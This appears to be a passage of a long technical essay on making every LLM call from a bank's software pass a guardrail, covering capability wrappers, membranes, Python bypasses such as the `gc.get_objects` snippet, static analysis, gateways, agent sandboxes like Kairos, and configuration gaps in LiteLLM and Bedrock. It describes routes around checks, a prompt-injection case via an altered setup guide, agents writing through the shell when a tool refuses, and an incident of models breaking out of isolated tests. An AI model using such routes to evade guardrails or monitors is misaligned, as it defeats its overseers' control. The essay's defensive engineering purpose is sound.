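3. `report` calls `caretaker("complete", prompt)`. The caretaker finds the client in `target`, forwards the call and returns the reply.
4. When the digest is finished, the start-up code calls `revoke()`, which empties `target`.
5. `report` still holds the caretaker, but its next call fails.

In E the caretaker can accept any operation under its own name, so `report` could make an ordinary call to `complete`.

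Several researchers had argued that capability systems can't withdraw access. Miller and Shapiro reply that those arguments considered only which references exist. By that measure, `report` never had access to the client, and it keeps its reference to the caretaker after step 4. Step 4 changes its authority, meaning the effects it can cause directly or through other objects. Likewise, the graph of references shows that `report` can reach the model through `GuardedModel`, but only the wrapper's code shows which prompts get through.

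If the programmer replaces the test for `None` with a search for account numbers, the caretaker becomes a guard much like `GuardedModel`. Both versions are safe only if the target doesn't give its callers direct access to itself, a weakness that Miller and Shapiro mention in a footnote.

Suppose the client has an operation `with_timeout`, which returns a new client, as OpenAI's `with_options` does. If `report` calls `caretaker("with_timeout", 5)`, it gets an unguarded client, and revoking the caretaker has no effect on that client. The language's rules allow this because the caretaker itself gave `report` the new client.

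### The membrane

A membrane prevents this by wrapping every object that passes through it, in either direction. Leaving out the switch for withdrawing access, Miller's version comes to this in Python:

```
def make_membrane(target):
    def wrap(value):
        if is_data(value):
            return value
        def guarded(operation, *arguments):
            wrapped = [wrap(a) for a in arguments]
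            return wrap(getattr(value, operation)(*wrapped))
        return guarded
    return wrap(target)
```

When `report` calls `with_timeout` through the membrane, the membrane wraps the result before returning it because the result is an object. `report` therefore gets a second guarded client instead of a bare one.

Wrapping the arguments deals with callbacks, such as the one that receives the client after a timeout. The membrane wraps the callback when it is passed in. When the client later calls the callback with itself as an argument, the membrane wraps the client too, so the callback receives a guarded client. The bank doesn't have to know in advance which operations return or pass objects.

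Miller lets data through unwrapped, because nobody can withdraw knowledge once it has been given. For the bank, the data is what needs checking, so the membrane needs two more lines:

```
        if is_data(value):
            if has_account_number(value):
                raise Refused("account number")
            return value
```

The membrane now searches every piece of text that crosses it, whichever operation carries the text, so it covers `translate` as soon as the supplier adds it. The membrane also helps when another task might change the shared message list after the search. It treats a list that can change as an object, so the client receives a wrapped list and has to read each message through the membrane, which searches the same text it hands over.

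This coverage has drawbacks. Like the hook on the HTTP client, the membrane would refuse many encoded photographs. It would also refuse a `count_tokens` call on a prompt containing an account number, even though the call sends nothing. Miller describes the simple version of the membrane as not yet efficient enough for practical use.

A membrane also does not intercept self-calls or text that never crosses it, such as the customer record that the client's `answer` operation looks up and sends to the model.

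A membrane can also leak access in the form of text. If the client keeps its API key in a readable field, the membrane treats the key as ordinary data and passes it through. Stefan and Mitchell, in *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ* (2011), found this kind of fault in Tahoe-LAFS, a file system in which a secret string gives access to a file or directory. Users with read-only access to a directory were supposed to be able only to read its contents. But a user with full access could save the directory's full-access string in a file there, and a reader who opened that file could then change the directory. Stefan and Mitchell confirmed the attack on the project's public test system. A membrane couldn't prevent it because the file system had no way to tell an access string from other text.

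The bank can close both gaps by guarding the client's network connection instead of the client. The start-up code creates a connection to the supplier, wraps it in an object that searches each request and adds the API key, and gives the client the wrapped connection. In an object-capability language, the client never holds the key and has no other way to reach the network, so the wrapper checks everything it sends. The bank no longer has to trust the supplier's library to keep the client private.

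### Running code that nobody has read

Object capabilities also let the bank's process run code written by an AI agent. Miller and Shapiro compare the problem to buying a pocket calculator from a manufacturer you don't trust. Its answers may be wrong, but if no wires come out of it, you can enter your finances without worrying that they will reach the manufacturer.

In their software version, one party supplies the code and another supplies all the references it starts with. A part of the system called the loader combines the two. The bank could load an agent's program with a reference to the guarded model and nothing else:

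```
load(agent_code, {"model": guarded_model})
```

The program can't open a connection, read the environment or search for the client, because each requires a reference it doesn't have. It can call the guarded model any number of times.

This works only for code that the bank loads itself. A service that is already running may have connections that the bank can't discover. Miller and Shapiro also set aside hidden signals, such as a program that conveys a secret through its timing. And an agent's program can still loop forever or use up the machine's memory.

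### Proving that a wrapper holds

Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017), in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, proved that wrappers can protect a program's private state against arbitrary other code. Their theorem concerns a small language with functions, changeable memory cells and concurrent threads. It depends on the idea of a low value, one that is safe to share because no code can extract a reference to private memory from it.

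Let *e* be a program with assertions, which are statements that something must be true at a certain point. Let *C* be any surrounding code in the same language, with no assertions of its own. The theorem, called robust safety, is that

if *e* provably returns only low values, then no assertion fails when *C* runs with *e*.

In the first example, the program creates a private memory cell containing 2. It exports one function that reads the cell and another that asserts the cell still contains 2. Surrounding code can call both functions in any order and from any number of threads, but it can't make the assertion fail, because neither function reveals the cell.

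In these terms, a private cell represents `GuardedModel`'s connection to the supplier. The wrapper searches each prompt and writes the permitted ones to the cell, and an assertion states that the cell never contains eight digits in a row. If the program exports only low values, the theorem implies that no other code can get an account number in that form into the cell.

The result rests on assumptions about the language:

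- A programmer can't write a memory address in the source code. Addresses arise only when a running program creates a cell.
- Code outside a function can't read the variables stored inside it.
- Untrusted code is written in the same language, so it can't include a component that reads memory directly.
- Built-in operators that receive only low values produce only low values.

Swasey and colleagues checked all their results with Coq, a program that verifies each step of a proof. These include the theorem itself and implementations of the caretaker and the membrane. Their specification of the caretaker turns Miller and Shapiro's footnote into a formal condition: a function may go inside a caretaker only if it returns a low value whenever it receives one. The client's `with_timeout` fails this condition, since it returns a bare client. For the membrane, they proved that a function *f* remains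 safe to share after the membrane turns it into

wrap ∘ *f* ∘ unwrap,

which converts the argument on the way in, runs *f*, and converts the result on the way out.

The proof shows that the design is sound, which no test could show. It doesn't cover an implementation in a language such as JavaScript, which has many more features. The small language has no network, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a program finishes. Swasey and colleagues also acknowledge that the proofs require often tedious manual work and that realistic languages would need more research.

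### A flaw in the caretaker

Model checking had already shown that some of these patterns fail under concurrency. A model checker searches every state that a small system can reach for one that breaks a rule. Murray, in *Analysing Object-Capability Security* (2008), used one to compare patterns in single-threaded languages and in operating systems that run many processes concurrently. Stefan and Mitchell repeated the work with a different tool and added repairs.

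The caretaker held in the single-threaded setting but failed in the concurrent one. In their version, a separate object stores whether access is on. The failure, put in terms of the bank's program, goes as follows:

1. `report` sends a call to the caretaker.
2. The caretaker asks whether access is on and receives the answer "yes".
3. The start-up code switches access off and receives confirmation.
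4. The caretaker, still using the earlier answer, forwards the call to the client.

This is another time-of-check to time-of-use fault. Stefan and Mitchell reproduced it with three processes in a subset of E. They repaired it by combining the switch and the forwarding in one object, so nothing can happen between them. The model checker explored 13,720,000 states of the repaired version without finding a violation. An attacker could still delay the request to switch access off, for example by flooding the network with messages.

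Both studies also found a flaw in sealing, a pattern that locks an object in a box that only a matching unsealer can open. In the concurrent setting, a caller with the unsealer but the wrong box could get the object if someone else used the right box at the same moment.

These findings don't contradict the 2017 proof, which covers a different caretaker. Swasey and colleagues' version takes a lock before it reads the switch and holds the lock until the forwarded call returns. With a model client, a reply that took three seconds would hold up every other call through the caretaker, as well as any attempt to withdraw access.

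The membrane passed in both studies, though the models were small and didn't explicitly create new objects. `GuardedModel` doesn't have the caretaker's fault because it has no switch. A version that blocks prompts once the program has read a customer's record would have that fault if one thread can read the record between another thread's check and its call.

### Moving the client in Rust

Rust's compiler prevents one of the most common bypasses, even though Rust isn't an object-capability language. The compiler tracks which variable owns each value. When a program passes a value to a function "by value", ownership moves to the function, and the compiler rejects any later use of the old variable.

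Docs.rs' *embacle 0.14.6* shows a guard that benefits from this. The embacle library gives twelve command-line AI tools a common interface, and its `GuardrailProvider` works much like `GuardedModel`. It keeps the inner provider in a private field, and its constructor takes that provider by value in a `Box`, which is a pointer with a single owner. With an invented `Client`, a program might contain these lines:

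```
let client = Client::new(key);
let model = GuardrailProvider::new(Box::new(client), checks);
client.complete(&request);    // the compiler rejects this line
```

AxonFlow's Python example leaves the programmer with two usable names, one of which may be unguarded. Here the original name stops working once the client is moved into the guard, and the compiler reports any later use of it before the program runs. The compiler also rejects the move if other code still holds a reference to the client, so `report` can't keep a reference it received earlier. Because the field holding the client is private, ordinary code outside the guard's module can't use `model.inner` to reach it.

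After a move, other values can still lead to the same model. If the client's type supports cloning, a programmer can write `client.clone()` before the second line and keep the copy. Rust also has shared pointers, such as `Arc`, which give one object several owners. A client built around an `Arc` can move into the guard while other code keeps its own pointer to the same connection. A reviewer can search the source for both. An API key in the environment is a bigger gap, as it is in Python. With embacle, other code could also start the same command-line tool directly.

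The compiler also helps with coverage, because `GuardrailProvider` has to define every required operation in the common interface. If a new version of the interface adds a required operation, the guard won't compile until someone writes it. But the compiler doesn't verify that the new operation runs the checks. In embacle, `complete_stream` checks the request but not the reply, a limitation documented in the source code.

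Ownership types protect a group of objects instead of a single value. Swasey and colleagues describe a 1998 type system by Clarke, Potter and Noble in which each object can own the hidden objects it is made of, and outside code can reach them only through their owner. The rule is called "owners-as-dominators" because, in graph theory, one node dominates another if every path to the second passes through the first. This is the condition for complete mediation given earlier. If the wrapper owned the client and the client owned its connection, well-typed code elsewhere couldn't hold a reference to either. The rule doesn't cover code that skips the type checker, or a second client created with the same key.

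### Why Python can't enforce this

Python gives programs nearly every ability that an object-capability language removes. Hiding the client inside a function, as the caretaker does, is no better than an underscore, because `caretaker.__closure__[0].cell_contents` returns it. Code doesn't even need a reference to the wrapper:

```
for thing in gc.get_objects():
    if isinstance(thing, Client):
        thing.complete(prompt)
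```

Python's standard library includes the `gc` module, which is meant to help programmers study memory use. Its `get_objects` function lists the objects that the garbage collector tracks, which normally include the client. Code that has no reference to the client can therefore get one, contrary to Miller's rule.

In a project called pysandbox, the Python core developer Victor Stinner tried to confine untrusted code by removing these features one at a time. He abandoned the project in 2013 and concluded that the sandbox had to surround the interpreter.

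The bank could instead write an interpreter for a much smaller language and run the agent's programs in that. Miller and Shapiro call this an arena, where the builder sets the rules. The programs could use only the operations the interpreter provides, such as arithmetic, loops and calls to the guarded model. But the agent would lose Python's libraries, which are often the reason for having it write Python.

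### Searching the program for bypasses

For code that its own programmers write, the bank can keep Python and search the program for bypasses. The simplest check is an import ban. A tool reads every file and rejects a code change if any file except the guard's imports the client library or a package for web requests. This catches a new feature that creates its own client, but not `report` calling an unguarded client that it received as an argument, because using an object requires no import. The tool also has to make exceptions for installed packages, many of which use the network for legitimate purposes.

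A call-graph check follows calls instead of imports. It builds a graph of possible calls and looks for a path to the network that avoids the guard. The shared interface makes this difficult, because the line `model.complete(prompt)` looks the same whether `model` is the wrapper or the client. If the tool can't determine which it is, it must either report a possible bypass or ignore one.

Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, avoided part of this difficulty by tracking what had been checked. They studied Linux Security Modules, a framework that adds permission checks, called hooks, throughout the Linux kernel. The developers had placed the hooks by hand, so they could have missed a path.

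The tool CQUAL adds labels to the types in a C program. Zhang and colleagues gave each sensitive object, such as a file or a network socket, the label `unchecked`. Functions that read or changed such an object required the label `checked`, and only a hook could change the label from `unchecked` to `checked`. CQUAL reported an error if any chain of calls passed an unchecked object to a function that required a checked one. A modified compiler and a set of scripts added most of the labels automatically.

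The first analysis of Linux 2.4.9 produced 524 errors, most of them false alarms. Many involved functions that only count how many parts of the kernel are using an object, or that set up a new one. Zhang and colleagues identified these "safe" functions by hand and ran the analysis again.

| Part of the kernel | Errors at first | Errors without the "safe" functions |
|---|---|---|
| File system | 73 | 37 |
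| Memory management | 18 | 14 |
| Networking | 431 | 73 |
| Communication between processes | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 524 | 126 |

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated an attack using one of the errors. When a program requested a lock on a file, the kernel found the file from its descriptor number and ran the hook on it. The kernel then passed the number, instead of the file, to a later function, which looked up the file again. Between the two lookups, another thread could make the number refer to a different file, so the kernel would lock a file that the hook had never checked. A user could lock a file used by the `login` program this way. The developers fixed the error after the researchers reported it.

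Ordinary tests would probably have missed this, because well-behaved programs don't switch files in the middle of a call. *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002) describes companion tools that examine the kernel while it runs. Those tools raise fewer false alarms but cover only the paths that the tests take.

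The static analysis left out global variables, which accounted for less than 2% of the sensitive objects. It could also miss cases where the kernel replaced a checked object with an unchecked one taken from a larger structure. A clean result would therefore have been good evidence of complete mediation, but not proof.

The bank can use the same idea with Python's optional type labels:

```
CheckedPrompt = NewType("CheckedPrompt", str)

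def check(prompt: str) -> CheckedPrompt:
    if has_account_number(prompt):
        raise Refused("account number in prompt")
    return CheckedPrompt(prompt)

def send(prompt: CheckedPrompt) -> str:
    return client.complete(prompt)
```

A type checker, which programmers run before the program, now rejects `send(letter)` unless the letter has been through `check`. It would also reject the retry helper's unchecked letters if the helper used `send`. It catches prompts that change after their check too, because joining a customer's record to a `CheckedPrompt` produces an ordinary string, which needs checking again. A programmer can skip the check by writing `CheckedPrompt(letter)`, but a text search finds every place where this happens. The team still needs the import ban to stop code from creating another client and avoiding `send`.

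Reflection, which lets a program choose an operation or a field by name while it runs, makes all these searches less reliable. A tool that looks for `.inner` finds `model.inner.complete(prompt)` but can miss `getattr(model, "in" + "ner")`. If the name comes from a settings file, no analysis of the code alone can determine which operation the program will call. To avoid missing a bypass, a tool has to flag every such call, and Python libraries use reflection so often that the false alarms could outnumber the real findings. Most tools ignore these calls instead, so they can miss real bypasses.

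Dynamic loading causes a similar problem, because the program acquires code that didn't exist when the tool ran. A plug-in may arrive after the last analysis, and an agent may write a new program for every task. The bank can analyse each program just before running it and refuse any that uses reflection, `exec` or an unapproved import. The agent would then have to write in a restricted version of Python, but it could still reach the client through any dangerous feature the tool overlooked.

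## Putting the check outside the program

Restricted languages and program searches leave the API key in the same process as the code that might misuse it. The bank can instead move the key into a separate process called a gateway. Its programs send their model calls to the gateway, which checks each call, adds the key, and forwards it to the supplier. If code calls the supplier directly, the supplier rejects the request because it has no key.

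### One call through a gateway

Suppose the bank gives `summarise` a token, which is a password that only the gateway accepts. With OpenAI's library, the programmer changes only the line that creates the client:

```
client = OpenAI(base_url=gateway_address, api_key=gateway_token)
```

A letter of complaint now takes this route:

1. `summarise` calls the client as before. The client builds a web request containing the letter and the token, and sends it to the gateway.
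2. The gateway receives the request in its own memory and finds that the token belongs to `summarise`.
3. The gateway searches the text for account numbers. If it finds one, it returns an error and sends nothing to the supplier.
4. Otherwise it builds a new request from the text it searched, adds the bank's API key, and sends the request to the supplier.
5. The supplier checks the key, runs the model and returns a reply.
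6. The gateway searches the reply and passes it to `summarise`.

Code in the program can still find the client through `model.inner`, an old reference or the `gc` module, but that client can only reach the gateway. If the client processes a batch of five prompts by calling its own `complete`, the gateway receives and checks all five requests. The gateway also checks the prompts that `answer` composes, including the one with the customer's record.

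The arrangement combines three measures, which support different premises of the guarantee:

| Measure | Premise it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway runs as a separate process | Tamper resistance, and part of binding check | Programs with the same privileges may read or stop the gateway |
| Only the gateway has the bank's key | Exclusive route | Calls made with someone else's key |
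| The network lets only the gateway contact outside services | Exclusive route | Traffic through any service that the rules still permit |

Process isolation stops the bank's programs from replacing `has_account_number` or changing a prompt after the gateway has received it. It works poorly if the gateway runs under the same user account as the programs, a problem that Jain and Sekar had with their monitor. On Linux, for example, a program can normally read the environment variables of other programs under its account, which may include the key. The gateway should have its own account or, better, its own machine.

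Key custody works only if the bank cancels every older key, since a copy may survive in a settings file or on a programmer's laptop. A stolen token is less dangerous than a stolen key because any calls a thief makes with it still go through the check.

Network rules can block model calls from code that doesn't need the bank's key. A third-party package might come with its own key or send text to another company's model. NeuralTrust, which sells a checking service called TrustGuard, warns customers that calls sent directly to a supplier bypass the service, so the network rules have to allow outbound traffic only through the proxy.

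The bank can test whether the gateway is the only route to a model by switching it off for a few minutes in a test environment. Any program that still gets replies from a model has another route, though the test covers only the calls that programs attempt while the gateway is off. Such tests matter because isolation can fail unnoticed. Anthropic described in a September 2026 report how a misconfiguration had connected supposedly isolated cybersecurity tests to the internet, where Claude models broke into real systems.

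None of the three measures provides full coverage or a correct check. Both still depend on the gateway's code and settings, as they depended on `GuardedModel`'s code.

### Ostia's delegating design

Operating-system researchers had already found that a separate checking process works better if it also performs the action. Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum's *Ostia* compares two designs for confining an untrusted program. In a filtering design, such as Janus's, a monitor only decides whether to allow the program's call, and the kernel carries out the call if it is allowed.

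Ostia uses a delegating design. When a confined program wants to open a file, the call goes through these steps:

1. A small library inside the program turns the system call into a message to a helper process.
2. The helper compares the request with the user's policy.
3. If the policy allows it, the helper opens the file itself.
4. The helper returns a descriptor for the open file, which the program uses to read and write.

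A fixed rule in the kernel blocks the program from opening files or network connections directly. Tampering with the library therefore gives the program no extra access, because the library has no privileges of its own. The same is true of the gateway's client library.

Delegation removed the race conditions in Janus because the helper controls both the check and the access. Copying arguments into the kernel had prevented only some of these races. Ostia also needed only about 200 lines of kernel code, and programmers could change how it handled a request without changing the kernel.

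The same distinction applies to services that check model calls. A service that returns a verdict and leaves the program to make the call is a filter. TrustGuard, for example, returns a status, and NeuralTrust leaves enforcement to the caller. If the bank's program asks for the verdict, it can ignore the answer or send different text, whereas a gateway that asks for the verdict and also holds the key can enforce it on the exact request it sends.

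Ostia doesn't check what the program reads or writes once it has a descriptor. That suits a policy about which files a program may open. The bank's policy covers every message, so its gateway must never hand an open connection to a program. For a Realtime session, the gateway has to relay each message itself.

### Catching every system call

Ostia relies on the kernel to block direct access. Other tools try to catch system calls by rewriting the program's machine code. In *Clair Obscur*, Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues (2025) studied the leading tools of this kind for x86-64 processors, the type in most PCs and servers. They found that existing tools couldn't reliably catch all system calls and might even corrupt a program's code and data, although some of the makers had presented their tools as suitable for general use.

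One difficulty is finding the right places to rewrite. A `syscall` instruction is two bytes, and the same two bytes can occur inside a longer instruction or in data. A tool that rewrites them there damages the program, but one that skips doubtful cases may miss a real call. A program can also generate new code while it runs.

K23 prepares a program before it starts and continues while it runs, combining several Linux interfaces with rewriting. The K23 paper reports that the tool overcomes the main limitations of earlier ones and remains highly efficient. It appeared 25 years after Jain and Sekar's paper, so completeness is hard even for specialists working on a decades-old interface.

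The bank's gateway avoids most of this problem. It doesn't have to catch every instruction that might start a model call, because a call without the key fails.

### Checks inside agent tools

An AI agent that writes and runs its own code can do harm without calling a model, for example by deleting files. Many coding agents check for this inside their individual tools. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined how well such agents protect the computers they run on. Ring 0 is the processor mode in which an operating system's kernel runs with full privileges. Li and colleagues argue that agents have acquired the functions of an operating system without its protections, and that whatever the model outputs runs by default with all the user's authority.

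One study compared 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, covering 19 areas, with what today's agents have. Only 11 had a true equivalent, and 65 were missing, including limits on resource use and logs that the agent can't alter. Some of the others existed in a weakened form that relied on the model's cooperation or on a check that another path bypassed.

Li and colleagues couldn't tell from documentation whether code enforced the protection in 25 mechanisms, so they tested these in 13 experiments on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The results matched their analysis for 16 mechanisms and allowed a more precise description of 7. The other 2 turned out to have weak protection instead of none.

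The main finding for wrappers is that access checks sat in individual tools instead of covering the whole process. If the file tool refused to write a file, the agent could still write it through the shell. A guarded client has the same gap if it checks `create` but forwards `with_raw_response` unchecked. Other checks relied on sources an agent could influence, such as a permission monitor whose model read text the agent controlled. The experiments tested whether each boundary held but did not measure how often a real attack would succeed.

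A sandbox around the agent limits the damage, but Li and colleagues point out that it doesn't separate the components inside it from one another. If the bank puts a gateway token in the sandbox, the agent's main task, its sub-agents and any downloaded extension can all use that token, and the gateway can't distinguish their requests.

### Holding effects until they are safe

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) checks what leaves the agent's environment instead of checking each tool. It runs unmodified agents inside a microVM, a small virtual machine with few connections to the outside. A monitor on the host machine receives every file change and network request that crosses the boundary. A write reaches the monitor in the same form whether it comes from the file tool, a shell command or a script that the agent wrote, so the agent can't avoid the check by using the shell.

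The monitor can release an effect, refuse it or defer it. A written policy lists the trusted sources, the sensitive data and the destinations that may receive such data. When the policy can't settle a case, the monitor defers the effect and lets the agent continue as if the effect had happened. A language model or a person later decides whether to release it.

In the paper's example, a developer asks an agent to set up a code repository, and the agent follows an online guide that an attacker has altered:

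1. The guide tells the agent to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code.
2. Legitimate guides do this too, so the monitor defers the write. The agent continues with a private copy of the files that includes the hook.
3. The agent saves a version, which runs the hook inside the microVM.
4. The hook tries to send the developer's private key to an outside address, and the policy refuses the request.
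5. With this evidence, the decision-maker discards the hook, which never reaches the developer's real files.

Ligatti and colleagues described this method of suppressing an action and inserting it later, and the same limit applies here. The monitor can delay a request by faking a confirmation, but only if the agent doesn't need the content of the response.

Kairos guarantees that every effect passes the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before release, and that refused effects never become visible outside. These guarantees hold even if the agent is hostile, provided the host and monitor are sound and the agent has no other channel to the outside. Hempel and colleagues don't guarantee that the monitor releases the right effects. The monitor tracks where data came from on the assumption that the agent doesn't deliberately encode values to hide their origin, so Base64 is a problem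 here as well.

Kairos reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence. A stricter version refused everything the policy couldn't approve instead of deferring the decision. It completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks and was not measurably safer, given the variation between runs.

Kairos wouldn't enforce the bank's policy, however, because Hempel and colleagues treat the connection to the model's supplier as internal and assume the supplier doesn't work with the attacker. An account number in a prompt would leave the bank through that connection. The bank could run its agents in Kairos and route their model calls through the gateway.

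### A target that rejects other credentials

A gateway is the only route if the service behind it refuses everyone else. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, apply this to agents that change cloud infrastructure, for example by opening a firewall port. The agent has no credentials for making changes. It submits a proposal to an approval service, which issues a signed certificate for that exact change. The agent then presents the certificate to the broker, which makes the change if every check succeeds:

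valid = signature ∧ match ∧ time ∧ policy ∧ revocation ∧ drift ∧ replay ∧ scope,

where ∧ means "and". The certificate must have a genuine signature, match the requested change, be within its time limit, and come from the current version of the policy. Nobody may have revoked it or used it before. The drift check compares the present state of the infrastructure with the state at the time of approval. If someone has shut down the network segment since then, the broker refuses to open the port. The scope check requires that the cloud service, or something else on the only path to it, can enforce every limit in the certificate.

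If all the checks succeed, the broker creates a short-lived credential for that change alone and uses it. If the broker can't reach the revocation service, it refuses the change. If it crashes and may already have sent the change, it treats the certificate as used, and the agent has to apply for another. He and Yu built a prototype for AWS and Kubernetes.

Much of this supports the binding check, as did Wu and colleagues' single-use permissions. He and Yu rely on the cloud service's own access rules for the exclusive route. Their guarantee requires that the service accept changes only from the broker and the credentials the broker creates, and that no agent keep its own credential. The guarantee does not cover emergency accounts for people, which need separate controls.

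This is still an assumption about deployment, as it was for the Agentic Reference Monitor, but it is easier to verify than a whole program. Administrators can list the identities that the service accepts and try a change with each of the others. Similarly, the bank can list the active keys on its supplier account and cancel all but the gateway's.

### The old faults in LiteLLM

LiteLLM's gateway holds the model providers' API keys and receives calls from many programs, so it can be the only route to the models. Its settings determine whether those calls are checked.

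LiteLLM guardrails have a `default_on` setting, which is `false` unless an administrator changes it. When it is `false`, according to LiteLLM's quick-start guide, a guardrail runs only if something selects it, such as a list of guardrail names in the request. A programmer who forgets the list can therefore send an unchecked prompt through a gateway that people assume is guarded. With `default_on: true`, the guardrail runs even if the caller sends an empty list. NeuralTrust tells its customers to use `default_on: true` because choosing guardrails per request is "not an access control worth relying on".

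LiteLLM's pass-through endpoints forward requests to a supplier's own endpoints without converting them. LiteLLM's *Guardrails on Pass-Through Endpoints* states that guardrails are off there unless an administrator enables them for each endpoint. Without that setting, requests bypass the gateway's guardrails, just as calls through `client.post` bypass a wrapper on a higher-level method.

A guardrail may also receive only part of a request. LiteLLM extracts text and images and sends them to the check. According to LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API*, the check receives tool calls from only three endpoints: Chat Completions, Responses and Anthropic's Messages. It receives tool definitions from the same three, but only on requests. A rule that searches tool-call arguments therefore won't work on other endpoints. Even on the Messages endpoint, guardrails did not cover the main system prompt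 until version 1.103.0, and an administrator can still exclude it.

Callers can influence some checks through the labels they send. In LiteLLM, an administrator can have a guardrail block most requests but only log those from a certain application, identified by the `User-Agent` header. The sending program writes that header, so another program can copy it and avoid the block. Identifying each application by a separate token would be safer.

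A check in a proxy can also come too late. NeuralTrust reports that, by default, LiteLLM runs TrustGuard's output check on a streamed reply after the user has received the text.

LiteLLM does better than OpenAI's guarded client when a check breaks. Its general-purpose guardrail interface fails closed by default, and the documentation describes the fail-open setting as "a complete bypass on failure".

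### Requiring a guardrail on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock can reject model calls that lack a guardrail, even when the caller has valid credentials. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces IAM Policy-based enforcement to deliver safe AI interactions* (2025) describes how an administrator can set this up with two rules in an access policy. The first rule allows calls that name a particular guardrail, such as version 1 of `exampleguardrail`, and the second denies calls that don't, whatever other permissions the caller has. Bedrock returns an access error when it denies a call.

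The rule applies to the four operations that call a model directly, whichever library a program uses. A leftover client can still reach Bedrock, but its calls to these operations must specify the guardrail. The bank therefore no longer needs to hide the client or keep every credential in one gateway.

AWS documents two exceptions, and both resemble faults in wrappers. A caller can tag the parts of a prompt that the guardrail should examine, and the guardrail ignores the rest. This lets the caller skip text that someone has already checked, but also exempt any other text in the prompt. The guardrail still examines the whole reply.

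The other exception concerns services that make several model calls on a user's behalf, such as Bedrock's own agents. Only some of those calls include the guardrail. The policy blocks the rest, so the service stops working. AWS recommends using a separate role, or set of permissions, for these services. That keeps them working, but the role also allows unguarded calls, so the bank has to limit which programs can use it.

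AWS later added a way to apply a guardrail automatically across an account or a whole organisation. *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) describes a setting, `input_tags`, that determines whether callers can use tags to exempt text from the guardrail. Setting it to `ignore` prevents this. The example policy in the same instructions sets it to `honor`, so an administrator who copies the example still lets callers exempt text.

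The administrator has to create and enforce the guardrail in every region where the organisation needs it. Models that don't support guardrails, such as those that turn text into lists of numbers for searching, return an error, which is the safer choice. In the released version, administrators can exclude particular models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*. Guardrails don't cover the blocks that contain a model's reasoning, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. If a program shows those blocks to customers, the bank needs another check for them.

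Bedrock's guardrail runs on AWS's computers, so a prompt has already left the bank when the check begins. This is acceptable if the bank trusts AWS with account numbers but wants to keep them from the model. If account numbers must not leave the bank, the bank needs its own gateway in front of Bedrock.

### Comparing the bill with the log

The bank can look for bypasses afterwards through reconciliation, which means comparing the supplier's count of requests with the gateway's log of checks. Suppose the supplier bills the bank for 10,000 requests in a day, and the gateway's log shows 9,940 checks on prompts. The difference of 60 is not necessarily the exact number of calls that went unchecked.

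Some checks lead to no bill, because the gateway refuses the prompt. Some requests appear on the bill without a check of their own, because the gateway retries a call it has already approved. Let *B* be the number of billed requests, *L* the number of logged checks, *x* the number of refusals and *r* the number of billed retries. If both records are complete and the supplier bills every approved call, the number of unchecked calls is

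*u* = *B* − *L* + *x* − *r*.

The same difference of 60 can therefore have very different explanations:

| Refused prompts (*x*) | Billed retries (*r*) | Unchecked calls (*u*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 45 | 20 | 85 |

Equal totals can also hide a bypass. If the bill and the log both showed 10,000, with 45 refusals and 20 retries, then 25 calls would have gone unchecked. The gateway should therefore log refusals and retries separately. Comparing individual requests instead of totals also helps. If the gateway records the identifier that the supplier returns with each reply, and the supplier can list the identifiers on the account, someone should investigate any call whose identifier is missing from the gateway's log.

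The bank has to count the right log lines. TrustGuard logs one line for the prompt and another for the reply, so counting both would double the number of checks. A request logged by the gateway also may not have been checked. LiteLLM can list the guardrails that ran on each request, and the list is empty if none did.

Even a perfect match between identifiers covers only the accounts that the bank compares, so it misses a call made with a programmer's personal key, which appears on a different bill. The match also doesn't prove that the check examined the whole prompt, finished before the gateway sent it, or reached the right verdict. The bank finds a mismatch only after the supplier has received the text.

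### What a gateway costs

Every call makes an extra trip to the gateway, and perhaps more to a checking service. The boundary itself can add negligible delay compared with a model call, which takes seconds. Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request. Separate checking services add more delay. TrustGuard needs two round trips for each turn of a conversation, and an agent may resend hundreds of kilobytes of text every time. With LiteLLM, a check with a five-second timeout and one retry can delay a call by ten seconds. The bank's search for eight digits needs no outside service, so it can run in the gateway and avoid most of this delay.

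A gateway also lacks information that a wrapper inside the program can use, such as the reason for the call, because it receives only a request and a token. For example, a wrapper can block a feature's prompts once the feature has read a customer's record, but a gateway can't detect the database read unless that also goes through it. The program could report the read in a header, but the rule would then depend on the program reporting it correctly. Separate tokens let the gateway apply different rules to `chat` and `report`, as long as the two run in separate processes and can't read each other's tokens. The bank can keep `GuardedModel` in the program for rules that need more context and use the gateway for rules that must hold whatever the program does.

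If the gateway stops, every feature that uses a model stops too. A bad central setting can have the same effect. AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns that one malformed guardrail identifier makes every Bedrock call fail across the organisation the policy applies to. Running several copies of the gateway protects against a broken machine but not against a bad setting, so AWS advises trying a policy on a few accounts first. An outage also creates pressure to hand out an emergency key, which lets calls reach the model without passing through the gateway. If the bank needs such a key, it should cancel the key as soon as the gateway is working again.

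The gateway also becomes an attractive target, because it may hold keys for several suppliers and its logs may contain the prompts of every program in the company. If the logs recorded refused prompts in full, they would contain the account numbers that the bank wanted to protect. A break-in at the gateway could expose more than a break-in at any one program, although the bank has fewer places to defend.

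A general gateway is also much harder to verify than `GuardedModel`, because it has code for many suppliers, endpoints and settings. The bank could write a small gateway that accepts one request format, runs one search and contacts one supplier. The bank's programs would lose streaming, images and the client library's other features until someone added them to the gateway, but a reviewer could read all the bank's code that handles the key.
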